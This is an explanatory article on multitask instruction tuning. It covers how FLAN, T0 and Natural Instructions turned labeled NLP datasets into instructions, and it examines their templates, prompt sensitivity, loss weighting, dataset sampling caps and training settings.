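# Multitask instruction tuning: FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions

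## What the method is and where it came from

Multitask instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out tasks from written descriptions. Researchers take existing labeled datasets from natural language processing (NLP), rewrite each example as an instruction with its answer, and train one model on many of these datasets at once. The aim is a model that can also do tasks it was not trained on when a user describes them. Google's FLAN, the BigScience collaboration's T0 and the Allen Institute for AI's Natural Instructions all appeared in 2021. OpenAI was working toward the same aim using answers and rankings from paid labelers, and its InstructGPT followed in early 2022.

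### What a base model does with a request

Both lines of work start from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. The standard example from the period is GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which OpenAI described in May 2020. GPT-3 produces a likely continuation of any text it is given, so its response to a request may not be an answer. OpenAI's web page *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives an example in which the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. GPT-3 continues with more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a page of homework prompts might well read that way, but it doesn't help the person who asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions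 with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) measured how often GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, made such errors. They gave it instructions modeled on those researchers had written for crowdworkers, and examined 150 outputs per task. When the task was to write questions about the highlights of a news story, 24% of the outputs added more highlights instead. When it was to write three sentences about a photo caption, 17% continued the caption and 19% continued the instructions. Efrat and Levy had requested access to GPT-3 but did not receive it, so these rates are for a model about a hundredth of its size.

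Users of GPT-3 could get around the problem by showing it the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two settings. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contains some solved examples (usually 10 to 100 in the paper's tests), followed by a new case for the model to complete. In the zero-shot setting, it contains only a description of the task. The model's parameters stay fixed in both. The examples turn the task into text prediction because, after several English sentences, each with its French translation, the most likely continuation of one more English sentence is its translation.

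GPT-3 sometimes scored much higher few-shot than zero-shot. On DROP, a reading comprehension dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, its score rose from 23.6 to 36.5 on F1, a 0 to 100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. On SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage, F1 rose from 59.5 to 69.8. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions with no accompanying passage, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. The gap was much smaller on CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage (81.5 to 85.0 F1), and on the high-school part of RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (45.5% to 46.8%). Natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, was hard in any setting. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset, every version of GPT-3 except the largest stayed near the 33% expected from guessing,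 even with examples, and the largest showed progress mainly on one of the dataset's three rounds.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who built FLAN, started from the zero-shot gap in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They suggest that a prompt without examples may look too little like the text used in pretraining, the base model's original training, for the model to do well on it. Brown and colleagues had already pointed out that an instruction can leave the form of the answer open. For example, a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-meter dash may not know what to put in it, and one finished example would show them. On either explanation, the model may have the skill but fail to apply it when given only a description of the task. If so, a modest amount of further training might teach the model to apply it. The inference results fit these explanations less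 well, because examples did little for most of the models on those tasks.

### From one task to many

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labeled examples of a task, which changes the model's parameters. Before GPT-3, this was the most common way to use a language model. For example, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains sentences from movie reviews, labeled by sentiment. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) used a version with 6,920 training sentences. One sentence, which describes a film as "a stirring, funny and finally transporting re-imagining of Beauty and the Beast", is labeled "positive". In ordinary fine-tuning, the model receives the sentence and learns to output the label. The input doesn't include a description of the task, because the task never varies. The resulting model sorts reviews, and a user who wants summaries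 needs a new dataset and another round of fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, and warned that a model trained so narrowly can come to depend on accidental features of its dataset.

Multitask instruction tuning instead uses a template (a fixed wording with slots) to turn the same record into an instruction. Wei and colleagues give the example "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", paired with a sentence from the review and the target answer "positive". The next training example might ask for a Chinese translation of "how are you", and another might ask a question about a passage. The researchers train a single model on all of these examples, then test it on a kind of task that they kept out of the mixture, such as natural language inference.

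Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, state the difference formally. An ordinary fine-tuned model M maps an input to an output, M(x) = y, and researchers test it on new inputs from the same task. A cross-task model also takes the task's instruction I, so that M(I, x) = y, and researchers train it on one set of tasks and test it on another, with no task in both. Training uses the standard objective of adjusting the parameters to lower −log p(y | I, x) for each example, a quantity that rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. The method therefore needs no new architecture or algorithm, only a different arrangement of the data. This arrangement does not guarantee that the model relies on I, since x alone often reveals the task.

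### The implicit-multitask hypothesis

GPT-2 provided part of the reason to expect that training on some tasks would help with others. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that the model, trained only to predict the text of millions of web pages, began to answer questions, translate and summarize. On CoQA it reached 55 F1 and matched or beat three of four baseline systems, without using any of the dataset's 127,000 or more training examples. The usual explanation is that web text contains many examples of tasks, so a model that learns to predict forum posts may also learn the structure of questions and answers.

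In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), who built T0, describe the way language models learn tasks from pretraining text as implicit multitask learning, but they doubt that it is entirely implicit. Many websites just list trivia questions with their answers, which is the data someone would collect to train a question-answering system. They hypothesize that such supervision, scattered through the pretraining text, accounts for a large part of the zero-shot ability of big models. If so, it should be more direct to collect many tasks, phrase them in natural language, and train on them explicitly. Sanh and colleagues hoped that this would work in a much smaller model than GPT-3 and make the model less sensitive to the exact wording of a prompt.

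Sanh and colleagues test whether explicit multitask training produces zero-shot ability. Success would lend some support to the idea that hidden task examples gave GPT-3 its own ability, but it would not establish it, because explicit training could help for other reasons, such as teaching the model what form an answer should take. Sanh and colleagues also take no position on why prompts help a model generalize, since other researchers had already questioned how much a prompt's meaning matters.

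### Forerunners

Most parts of the method existed separately before 2021. In June 2018, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce cast ten tasks, including translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, as questions about a text and trained one network on all ten. They expected that describing tasks in words would let a model perform completely new ones. But they had no large pretrained language model to start from, and their zero-shot tests stayed close to the training tasks. They tested the network on Amazon and Yelp reviews after it had trained on movie reviews, or replaced the words "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry". For a new kind of task, picking out names in a text, they fine-tuned the network again.

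*UnifiedQA* (2020) started from a pretrained model and used a single system to handle four formats of question answering. It generalized to new datasets in those formats, but it covered only question answering. Sanh and colleagues write that a model with one fixed prompt format typically fails on tasks that can't be expressed in that format.

Other multitask models of the time marked each task with a short code at the start of the input. In *Learning from Task Descriptions*, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) observed that such a code often carries almost no information, so a model cannot use a new code to work out what a new task requires. They proposed describing each task in full instead. Their dataset, ZEST, applies each description to about twenty passages to check whether a model has mastered the task and not just one instance of it. Their best model, based on Google's T5, scored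 12%, against an estimated 42% for people. Every description in ZEST is a question about a passage, such as whether a visitor can hike to a waterfall at a given national park, so the dataset does not cover translation or free composition.

Efrat and Levy took varied, detailed instructions from real crowdsourcing jobs, but they did not train a model on them. They tested whether GPT-2 could already follow instructions and found that it mostly could not. When told to write out the nth word of a sentence, it succeeded 2% of the time.

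### The projects of 2021 and 2022

Mishra and colleagues were the first of the groups here to train a pretrained model on written instructions for varied tasks and test it on other tasks. They obtained the instructions that the builders of nine datasets had given to crowdworkers, and split them into steps, each of which became a task. For FLAN, released in September 2021, and T0, released in October, researchers instead wrote their own instructions for datasets that were already public. Wei and colleagues remark that building so many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, then expanded Natural Instructions with the help of 88 contributors and trained a model, Tk-Instruct, on the result. Google's second collection, Flan 2022, is largely a merger of earlier ones. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The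 Flan Collection*, describe it as combining the data of FLAN, T0's pool of prompts and Super-NaturalInstructions with further material for reasoning, dialogue and programming.

| Project | Date | Group | Base model and parameters | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | Allen Institute for AI | BART, 140 million | 61 tasks in 6 categories |
| FLAN | September 2021 | Google | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion | 62 datasets in 12 clusters |
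| T0 | October 2021 | BigScience | T5+LM, 11 billion | 62 datasets in 12 tasks, including those held out for testing |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (Tk-Instruct) | April 2022 | Allen Institute for AI, with outside contributors | T5, 11 billion | 1,616 tasks of 76 types |
| Flan 2022 | October 2022 | Google | T5+LM and PaLM, up to 540 billion | 1,836 tasks |

T5 originally learned to fill gaps in a text, and T5+LM is the same model after extra training to continue text, as GPT-3 does.

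The counts in the last column of the table are not directly comparable because the projects counted different things. Mishra and colleagues count writing questions for two different datasets as two tasks, whereas Sanh and colleagues use "task" for a whole family of datasets. Natural Instructions, with 61 tasks, therefore looks about as broad as FLAN, with 62 datasets, but it draws mostly on question-answering data, while FLAN spans translation, summarization, sentiment and more. Longpre and colleagues, who place these projects on a timeline, treat all such counts as estimates.

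Wei and colleagues call the method instruction tuning, while Sanh and colleagues call essentially the same procedure multitask prompted training. Longpre and colleagues also use "instruction tuning" for training on human feedback, so the longer name, multitask instruction tuning, is less ambiguous.

### InstructGPT's route

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI relied on people rather than on the existing research datasets that the multitask projects used. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts that came from OpenAI's customers or that they wrote themselves, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these demonstrations. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an output by predicting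 how much the contractors would prefer it. In the last stage, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted GPT-3's parameters toward answers with higher scores. Using human preferences as a reward in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to summarization. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, like FLAN's training, but its requests and answers come from customers and hired writers.

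## Writing instructions for existing datasets

A labeled dataset usually contains no instructions. It stores each example as a set of fields, which for natural language inference are a premise, a hypothesis and a label. In one record from RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a dataset with two labels, the premise is the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" and the hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq". The label means that the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Before a model can train on this record, someone has to decide how to word the question and what form the answer should take.

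FLAN used short templates written by its own researchers, T0 invited volunteers to write templates with a shared tool, and Natural Instructions reused the directions given to crowdworkers. The table shows the RTE record in each form.

| Form | What the model receives | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? OPTIONS: yes, no | no |
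| T0 | Given No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Is it guaranteed true that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? | No |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task (decide whether the first sentence clearly entails the second, and answer "1" if it does and "0" if not), some worked examples, then the premise as sentence 1 and the hypothesis as sentence 2 | 0 |

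The first row uses FLAN's template for RTE, and the second uses a T0 template for AX-g, a similar dataset with two labels. Natural Instructions has no inference dataset, so the last row comes from its successor, which includes this record as a worked example.

### FLAN's templates

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each of FLAN's 62 datasets. They gave each dataset its own templates because even datasets of the same kind differ in small ways. For example, one contains movie reviews and another contains Yelp reviews. During training, each example appears in one of its dataset's ten templates, chosen at random. The instructions are typically a single sentence.

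The wording of the instructions is close to what someone would say to a person doing the task. Earlier formats had other purposes. For several tasks, T5's format puts an abbreviation of the dataset's name in front of the record and labels the two sentences. GPT-3's format imitates web text. It gives the premise, the word "question", the hypothesis and the choices "true, false, or neither", then ends with the word "answer", so that the most likely continuation is one of the choices.

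Base models perform much better with GPT-3's prompt format than with FLAN's. When Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model, the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". With FLAN's templates, it scored near zero on most tasks that involve writing text, so they tested it with GPT-3's prompts instead. Their comparisons of FLAN with its base model therefore involve a change in prompt wording as well as training.

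In FLAN, prompts for classification tasks also include the word OPTIONS and a list of the allowed answers. This addresses a weakness of rank classification, which selects the answer from a fixed list to which the model gives the highest probability. If the list is "yes" and "no", a model may give more total probability to positive answers but divide it among "yes", "correct", "that's right" and other phrasings, so that "no" is more probable than "yes". When the prompt contains the list, the model can learn to use the listed forms.

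The suffix also lets each dataset have its own answer choices. RTE has "yes" and "no", and ANLI adds "It's impossible to say". OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, has four choices for each question, such as "dirt" and "pesticides". FLAN's test prompts also list the choices, so its classification scores measure how well it picks from them.

Up to three of the ten templates for a dataset reverse the task. A movie review labeled "positive" normally becomes a question about sentiment, but a reversed template asks the model to write a positive review and uses the original review as the target. A reversed template for an inference dataset could similarly ask for a sentence that follows from the premise. Wei and colleagues included reversed templates to make the data more varied. These templates also produce long answers from datasets whose labels are single words.

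### T0's open call and PromptSource

Sanh and colleagues wanted T0 to handle requests phrased in many ways. They asked contributors for varied prompts instead of looking for a best wording, because researchers did not agree on what makes a prompt effective. Thirty-six volunteers from 24 institutions in 8 countries answered their open call and worked in a purpose-built tool. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) presents this tool as both a development environment and a repository for prompts.

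In PromptSource, each prompt consists of an input template, a target template and metadata. One input template for natural language inference reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", where the words in braces stand for fields of the record. The dataset stores its labels as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the metadata contain the list "yes, maybe, no". The target template uses the record's number to pick a word from the list. Contributors see the prompt filled in with a real record next to the editor, and can scroll through many more records to check that the template works.

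For the templates, Sanh and colleagues chose Jinja, a language for generating web pages, as a compromise between arbitrary Python code and fixed rules. Python would let contributors express anything, but other researchers would find the templates hard to analyze. Fixed rules would be easy to analyze, but the group found that it could not list enough of them to cover so many datasets. Jinja allows a little logic, so a template can, for example, skip records that it does not fit or choose one of several correct answers. Contributors can also store the valid answers separately, which makes rank classification possible later.

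The main guideline was that a prompt should be grammatical and understandable to a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task. Sanh and colleagues removed prompts that required counting or numerical positions. For example, some question-answering datasets record where in the passage the answer starts and ends, but T0's prompts have the model give the words themselves. Otherwise, contributors could be as inventive as they liked. One prompt for detecting duplicate questions is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

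The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when Sanh and colleagues described it, an average of 11.7 per dataset. They trained T0 on 39 of the datasets. P3 also includes reversed tasks, such as writing a document from its summary. They used these to train T0 but not to test it, because the datasets' usual metrics and published scores do not apply to reversed tasks.

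The guideline did not require a dataset's prompts to mean the same thing, and some do not. The prompts for AX-g include "Can we infer that", "Are we justified in saying that" and "Is it guaranteed true that". In ordinary English, a passage can justify a claim without guaranteeing it, yet the correct answer to a record is the same under all three prompts. If a model's score varies between prompts, this may sometimes be because the model responds to a real difference in meaning.

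### Instructions written for crowdworkers

Mishra and colleagues obtained both the directions given to crowdworkers and the workers' raw work, which provided real inputs and answers for each step of building a dataset. QASC (a science question dataset) has 7 such steps and MC-TACO (questions about time) has 19. The tasks from QASC include writing a fact about a topic, combining two facts, writing a question, answering it and inventing a wrong answer. Many of the 61 tasks are therefore intermediate steps that standard benchmarks leave out.

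The directions came from different people and looked very different, so Mishra and colleagues fitted them to one schema:

- a title
- a prompt, which is a one-sentence command that comes just before the input
- a definition, which holds the detailed instructions
- things to avoid
- emphasis and caution, for points that the original directions highlighted
- positive and negative examples, with reasons and, for the negative ones, suggested corrections

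In one MC-TACO task, the definition asks for a question about how long an event in a given sentence lasts, and explains what event duration means. The "things to avoid" field rules out questions that the sentence already answers. The positive example gives a sentence about Jack, who was tired after playing basketball, and asks how long he played. The negative example gives the sentence "He spent two hours on his homework" and asks how long the homework took, which the sentence already states. Since each part has its own field, researchers can remove one and measure the effect.

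The process took 6 to 34 hours per task. Most of the variation came from extracting inputs and outputs from the workers' raw files, which took between half an hour and a day. To check the result, Mishra and colleagues had people answer 240 examples from 12 of the tasks by following the instructions, and more than 96% of the answers were correct.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting helped a model. For one task from each of four datasets, they gave GPT-3 either the raw directions or the version in their schema without its negative examples. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, a 0 to 100 measure of word overlap with a reference answer. With the rewritten version, the score rose from 12.5 to 25.8 on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, from 6.9 to 17.7 on CosmosQA, which tests common sense about a passage, from 5.0 to 42.6 on MC-TACO, and from 3.7 to 51.3 on QASC. These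 gains are large, but their cause is unclear because the two versions differed in several ways. The raw directions averaged 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and covered every step of building a dataset, while the rewritten version averaged 950 tokens and covered one step. The researchers had also edited the text and added examples and explanations where these were missing.

Few datasets come with such complete directions, so this approach alone could not cover many datasets. For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues simplified the schema by merging the definition, the things to avoid and the emphasis into one definition. They dropped the title and the prompt, and kept the examples with their explanations. The 88 contributors, some of them students taking part as a class project, could use existing datasets, intermediate steps from crowdsourcing, or invented tasks such as finding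 the longest palindrome in a string. Wang and colleagues encouraged them to use a dataset's original directions where available, so some instructions in the collection were written before the data and others after it.

Contributors submitted each task on GitHub, where an automatic test checked for problems such as duplicate examples and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instructions, typically over four to six rounds. For English tasks, Wang and colleagues also asked three crowdworkers for comments and revised the definition.

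Some flaws remained after this review. The explanation for the Iraq record states that, according to the first sentence, Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction, but that headline reports only that none had been found yet. The label is still correct, but the explanation teaches the kind of mistake that inference datasets are supposed to catch.

### What short templates leave out

Wang and colleagues compared the length of the instructions in these collections. The average is 8.2 words in FLAN, 24.8 in PromptSource, 56.6 in Super-NaturalInstructions and 134.4 in the original Natural Instructions.

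The difference reflects when and why people wrote the text. Researchers write directions for crowdworkers before the data exists, and they have to specify what counts as a good answer, or the workers will produce the wrong thing. A template comes afterward, when the answers exist, so its author can just name the task. Mishra and colleagues show this with several datasets that both collections cover. Their instructions for DROP explain that an answer can be a number, a date or a phrase from the text, limit each phrase to five words and specify how to write a date. A PromptSource template for the same dataset contains the passage, the question and the sentence "Can you tell me the answer?" Someone who saw only this template could find the right answer and still write it in a form that counts as wrong.

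In a small test on two datasets, GPT-3 did slightly better with the longer instructions from Natural Instructions than with the prompts from PromptSource. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions scored 47 against 43 on Quoref and 10 against 6 on DROP. The original GPT-3 scored 13 against 2 on Quoref and 3 against 2 on DROP. Part of this advantage may come from the format alone, because the longer instructions describe the form of the reference answers, and answers score higher when they match the reference answers.

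Directions for crowdworkers have their own faults, because they repeat points to help people and include details that matter only on a crowdsourcing site. The DROP directions warn workers that an AI in the background will also try to answer each question, and that they can't submit a question if the AI's answer matches theirs. Mishra and colleagues had to exclude tasks that depended on a model in this way.

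### How many wordings to write

A model that sees only one wording for each dataset might learn to respond to that wording and fail when a user phrases the request differently. Writing many templates was meant to prevent this, and both Sanh and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested whether it did.

Sanh and colleagues trained versions of T0 with different numbers of prompts per dataset, keeping the datasets and the number of training steps fixed. One version had one randomly chosen prompt per dataset. Another had all the prompts for the original tasks, an average of 5.7 per dataset. The full T0 added prompts for reversed tasks and others that depart from a dataset's purpose, which raised the average to 8.03. The base model, which had no such training, was the zero-prompt case. They tested the models on 11 datasets from kinds of task that T0 had not trained on, using several prompts for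 each dataset and reporting the median accuracy. The table gives some of these medians. CB is a small inference dataset, and in Story Cloze, the model must choose the right ending to a short story.

| Test dataset | 0 prompts | 1 prompt | 5.7 prompts | 8.03 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
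| Story Cloze | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 |

The first prompt adds 14 points on average, and the others together add about 5. Going from 1 prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets. Sanh and colleagues report a further rise on 9 datasets when they added the remaining prompts, although the medians in their appendix rise on 8. Almost half of the average gain beyond the first prompt comes from CB, whose test set has only 56 examples, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by almost 2 points. The evidence that extra wordings raise accuracy is therefore fairly weak.

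Sanh and colleagues also measured the spread in accuracy between prompts, using the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). A single training prompt did not reliably reduce it. Going from 1 to 5.7 prompts reduced it on 7 of the 11 datasets, and adding the rest reduced it on 8. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 reduced it on only 1 of the 5 test datasets in that comparison. Extra prompts therefore seem more useful than extra datasets for making a model less sensitive to phrasing, though neither reduced the spread on every test dataset.

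Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from additional templates. They trained models with 1, 4 or 10 templates per dataset and tested them on three held-out task clusters. Additional templates made a negligible difference to average performance with one dataset in each training cluster, and no difference with up to four. Using more datasets per cluster improved performance by almost 10%. They had written ten templates per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one, and they called the result striking. They suggest that models as large as theirs may not easily overfit to a single task.

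Another explanation, from Sanh and colleagues, is that their prompts vary more in length and style than FLAN's. Ten near-copies of a sentence might well teach a model little more than one. But the models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, and neither group trained its own model on the other's templates. The results are also closer than they first appear, because one wording per dataset gave most of the average performance in both experiments. Adding more wordings most clearly helped T0 by narrowing the spread between prompts, whereas the FLAN experiment measured average performance.

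It is also hard to tell from T0's last step how much reversed tasks help, because that step added more prompts and new kinds of task at the same time. The Flan 2022 project later measured the gain from reversed tasks separately.

### Sensitivity to wording

Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same ten RTE prompts that they used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% on the one prompt that was identical to the prompt in its original paper. On the other nine, its median was 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. T0's median over all ten was 81.2%. GPT-3's interquartile range on the nine prompts was only 1.3 points, but this doesn't show robustness, because the model failed on nearly all of them.

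The 58.8% is also below the 63.5% that OpenAI had published for the same wording. The two figures may come from different models, since OpenAI did not disclose which model from its paper it was selling through its interface. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the published figure came from trying several prompts and keeping the best. For T0 they report the median over all prompts. Picking the prompt that scores best on the evaluation data would leak information from that data, so the test would no longer be truly zero-shot. A score for a single prompt can also make a model look more capable than it would be for users who phrase the request in their own way.

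Multitask instruction tuning reduced models' sensitivity to prompt wording but did not remove it. FLAN averaged 64.1% on CB, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between templates. A template that did well on a separate set of examples reached 83.9%. The sensitivity varied widely between datasets, and on ANLI the standard deviation was below 1.5 points. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the standard deviation on CB to 4.4 points.

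T0 did better on some tasks when the prompts contained no instructions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four sentences best continues a description of an everyday scene. T0's median accuracy was 33.7% with prompts that included instructions and 57.9% with prompts that gave only the text to continue. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are largely redundant for a task that already consists of completing a text. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two names fills a blank.

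A model can also overfit to one collection's style. On the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, T0 scored 32.3 ROUGE-L and its base model 30.2, although T0 had improved greatly over the base model on its own test datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the long definitions and examples in Super-NaturalInstructions differ too much from the prompts T0 was trained on. The wide variety within P3 apparently did not prepare T0 for other kinds of instructions.

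### Limits inherited from the datasets

Better wording cannot add tasks that no dataset contains. In their original form, 32 of the 39 datasets used to train T0 have a label, a choice or a short answer as the output. The other seven are five summarization datasets and two for turning structured data, such as a table of facts about a person, into text. Super-NaturalInstructions is much broader, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its tasks are also skewed toward short responses, which may reflect what was available in the field. Reversed templates compensate a little, but a reversed sentiment dataset teaches a model to write reviews like those in the dataset, whether or not they are good.

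The collections are mostly in English. P3 deliberately excluded other languages and programming languages, and Natural Instructions had only English tasks. FLAN includes other languages mainly through its translation datasets. In Super-NaturalInstructions, 576 of the 1,616 tasks are not purely English and the collection covers 55 languages, but Wang and colleagues still describe it as biased toward English. Their final check by crowdworkers covered only the English tasks because good workers in other languages were hard to find.

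Finally, a program can score most of the tasks, because researchers built most of these datasets as benchmarks and gave each example a reference answer. Decisions about testing reinforced this tendency, as when Mishra and colleagues excluded tasks without a fairly reliable automatic score from their test set. People often ask assistants for advice or poems, but such requests rarely appear in these collections because they have many good answers and no obvious reference.

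## Mixing the datasets and training the model

Templates turn every dataset into the same kind of text. Researchers still have to decide which parts of that text the model should learn to predict, how often to sample from each dataset, and how long to train.

### Which tokens count

During training, the model predicts each answer one token at a time. For example i, let Pᵢ be the instruction together with its input, and let rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and so on be the tokens of the answer Rᵢ. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss as

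L = − [ Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(rᵢⱼ | Pᵢ, rᵢ₁, …, rᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) ] / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

where |Rᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per answer token. Suppose the answer is the single token "no". If the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the sum, and if the model gives it 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

The instruction appears only to the right of the bar, so the model takes it as input but does not learn to generate it. This is true of T0 because one part of the network (the encoder) processes the input and another (the decoder) generates the answer. A decoder-only model, such as FLAN's base model, processes the instruction and answer as one sequence, and in pretraining it learned to predict every token. The usual practice with such models is to set the loss on the instruction tokens to zero.

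Averaging the loss over tokens also gives long answers more influence. If a batch contains a 60-token summary and a one-token "no", 60 of the 61 terms in the sum come from the summary. Summaries and reversed tasks therefore affect training more than you would expect from the number of examples.

### Giving the instruction some weight

Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether ignoring the instruction tokens in the loss is best. Their loss multiplies the instruction terms by a weight λp and the answer terms by a weight λr, then divides the sum by the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The standard loss has λp = 0 and λr = 1. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same objective as pretraining.

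They trained 525 models, one for each combination of 35 pairs of weights, five base models (with 1 to 8 billion parameters) and three datasets. The datasets were LIMA (1,000 carefully chosen examples), Alpaca-Cleaned (52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model) and a sample of 150,000 examples from Tülu 2, a mixture that includes Flan 2022 data. They then averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation.

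The standard loss was not the best in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best pair of weights improved on its score by a relative 6.55% on average. Six of the gains were above 10% and nine were below 5%. The largest was 20.25%, for Mistral-7B on Alpaca-Cleaned, with λp = 0.6 and λr = 0.4.

These averages probably overstate the benefit. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best pair separately for each combination, using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain. Even if the weights made no difference, the best of 35 pairs would usually beat any given pair by chance. Only 5 of the 35 pairs ignore the instruction (λp = 0), which makes the new loss the standard loss times a constant and at most changes the size of the training steps. Yet one of those five did best in more than 40% of cases when each benchmark is taken separately. The study therefore gives some reason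 to try a small weight on the instruction, but little evidence that ignoring it is a serious mistake. Chatterjee and colleagues also acknowledge that no one pair of weights is best for every model and dataset.

Part of the gain remained after a second stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers kept the weights that had done best before this stage, the models still scored 2.44% higher on average than those that started from the standard loss. The standard loss made models least sensitive to small changes in a prompt, such as spelling errors, in only one of the 15 combinations.

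It is unclear whether FLAN or T0 would have gained from the change. Templated tasks usually pair a long input with a short answer. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, Shi and colleagues had found that learning to predict the instruction helps mainly in this situation, or when there are few training examples. In Chatterjee and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, larger instruction weights did best on datasets with relatively long answers, but they compared only three datasets, none of which consists only of templated tasks.

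### Sampling in proportion to size, with a cap

T0's training datasets differ in size by a factor of about 100. If researchers simply shuffled them together, a few large datasets would supply most of the examples. If they drew equally from each dataset, the model would see the small ones so many times that it might memorize them. FLAN and T0 both use a compromise from the work that introduced T5, by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. It samples in proportion to size, but treats any dataset above a limit K as if it had only K examples. If dataset m has eₘ examples, the probability of drawing from it is

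rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σₙ min(eₙ, K)

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues first capped every dataset at 30,000 examples and then set K to 3,000. The table shows the effect on a mixture of three datasets whose counted sizes add up to 6,500.

| Examples in dataset | Counted as | Share with the cap | Share without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 46% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 46% | 9% |
| 500 | 500 | 8% | 1.5% |

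The cap still leaves the smallest dataset with a small share of the training. Each of its examples is as likely to appear as one in the middle dataset, and ten times as likely as one in the largest. Examples beyond the cap add variety to a large dataset but don't increase its share.

T0 has a higher limit and a different rule. Sanh and colleagues count any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates, so a dataset of 600,000 examples with ten templates counts as 50,000. The division makes sense if each template's version of the dataset enters the mixture separately, since the ten versions then add up to 500,000. But the rule has an odd jump at the threshold, because a dataset of 490,000 examples still counts in full.

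For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues limited the data itself to at most 6,500 examples per task. The exact value of a cap may not matter much within a reasonable range. When Raffel and colleagues raised their cap, K, from 65,536 to 262,144, none of the seven scores they report changed by more than about two points. But they trained and tested T5 on the same tasks, and FLAN's cap is far below that range.

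### The training runs

The table compares the settings for the largest models. The number of steps for T0 comes from its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters.

| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 12,200 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per step | 8,192 | about 1.05 million, inputs only | about 1.05 million |
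| Total tokens | about 246 million | about 12.8 billion | about 1.05 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
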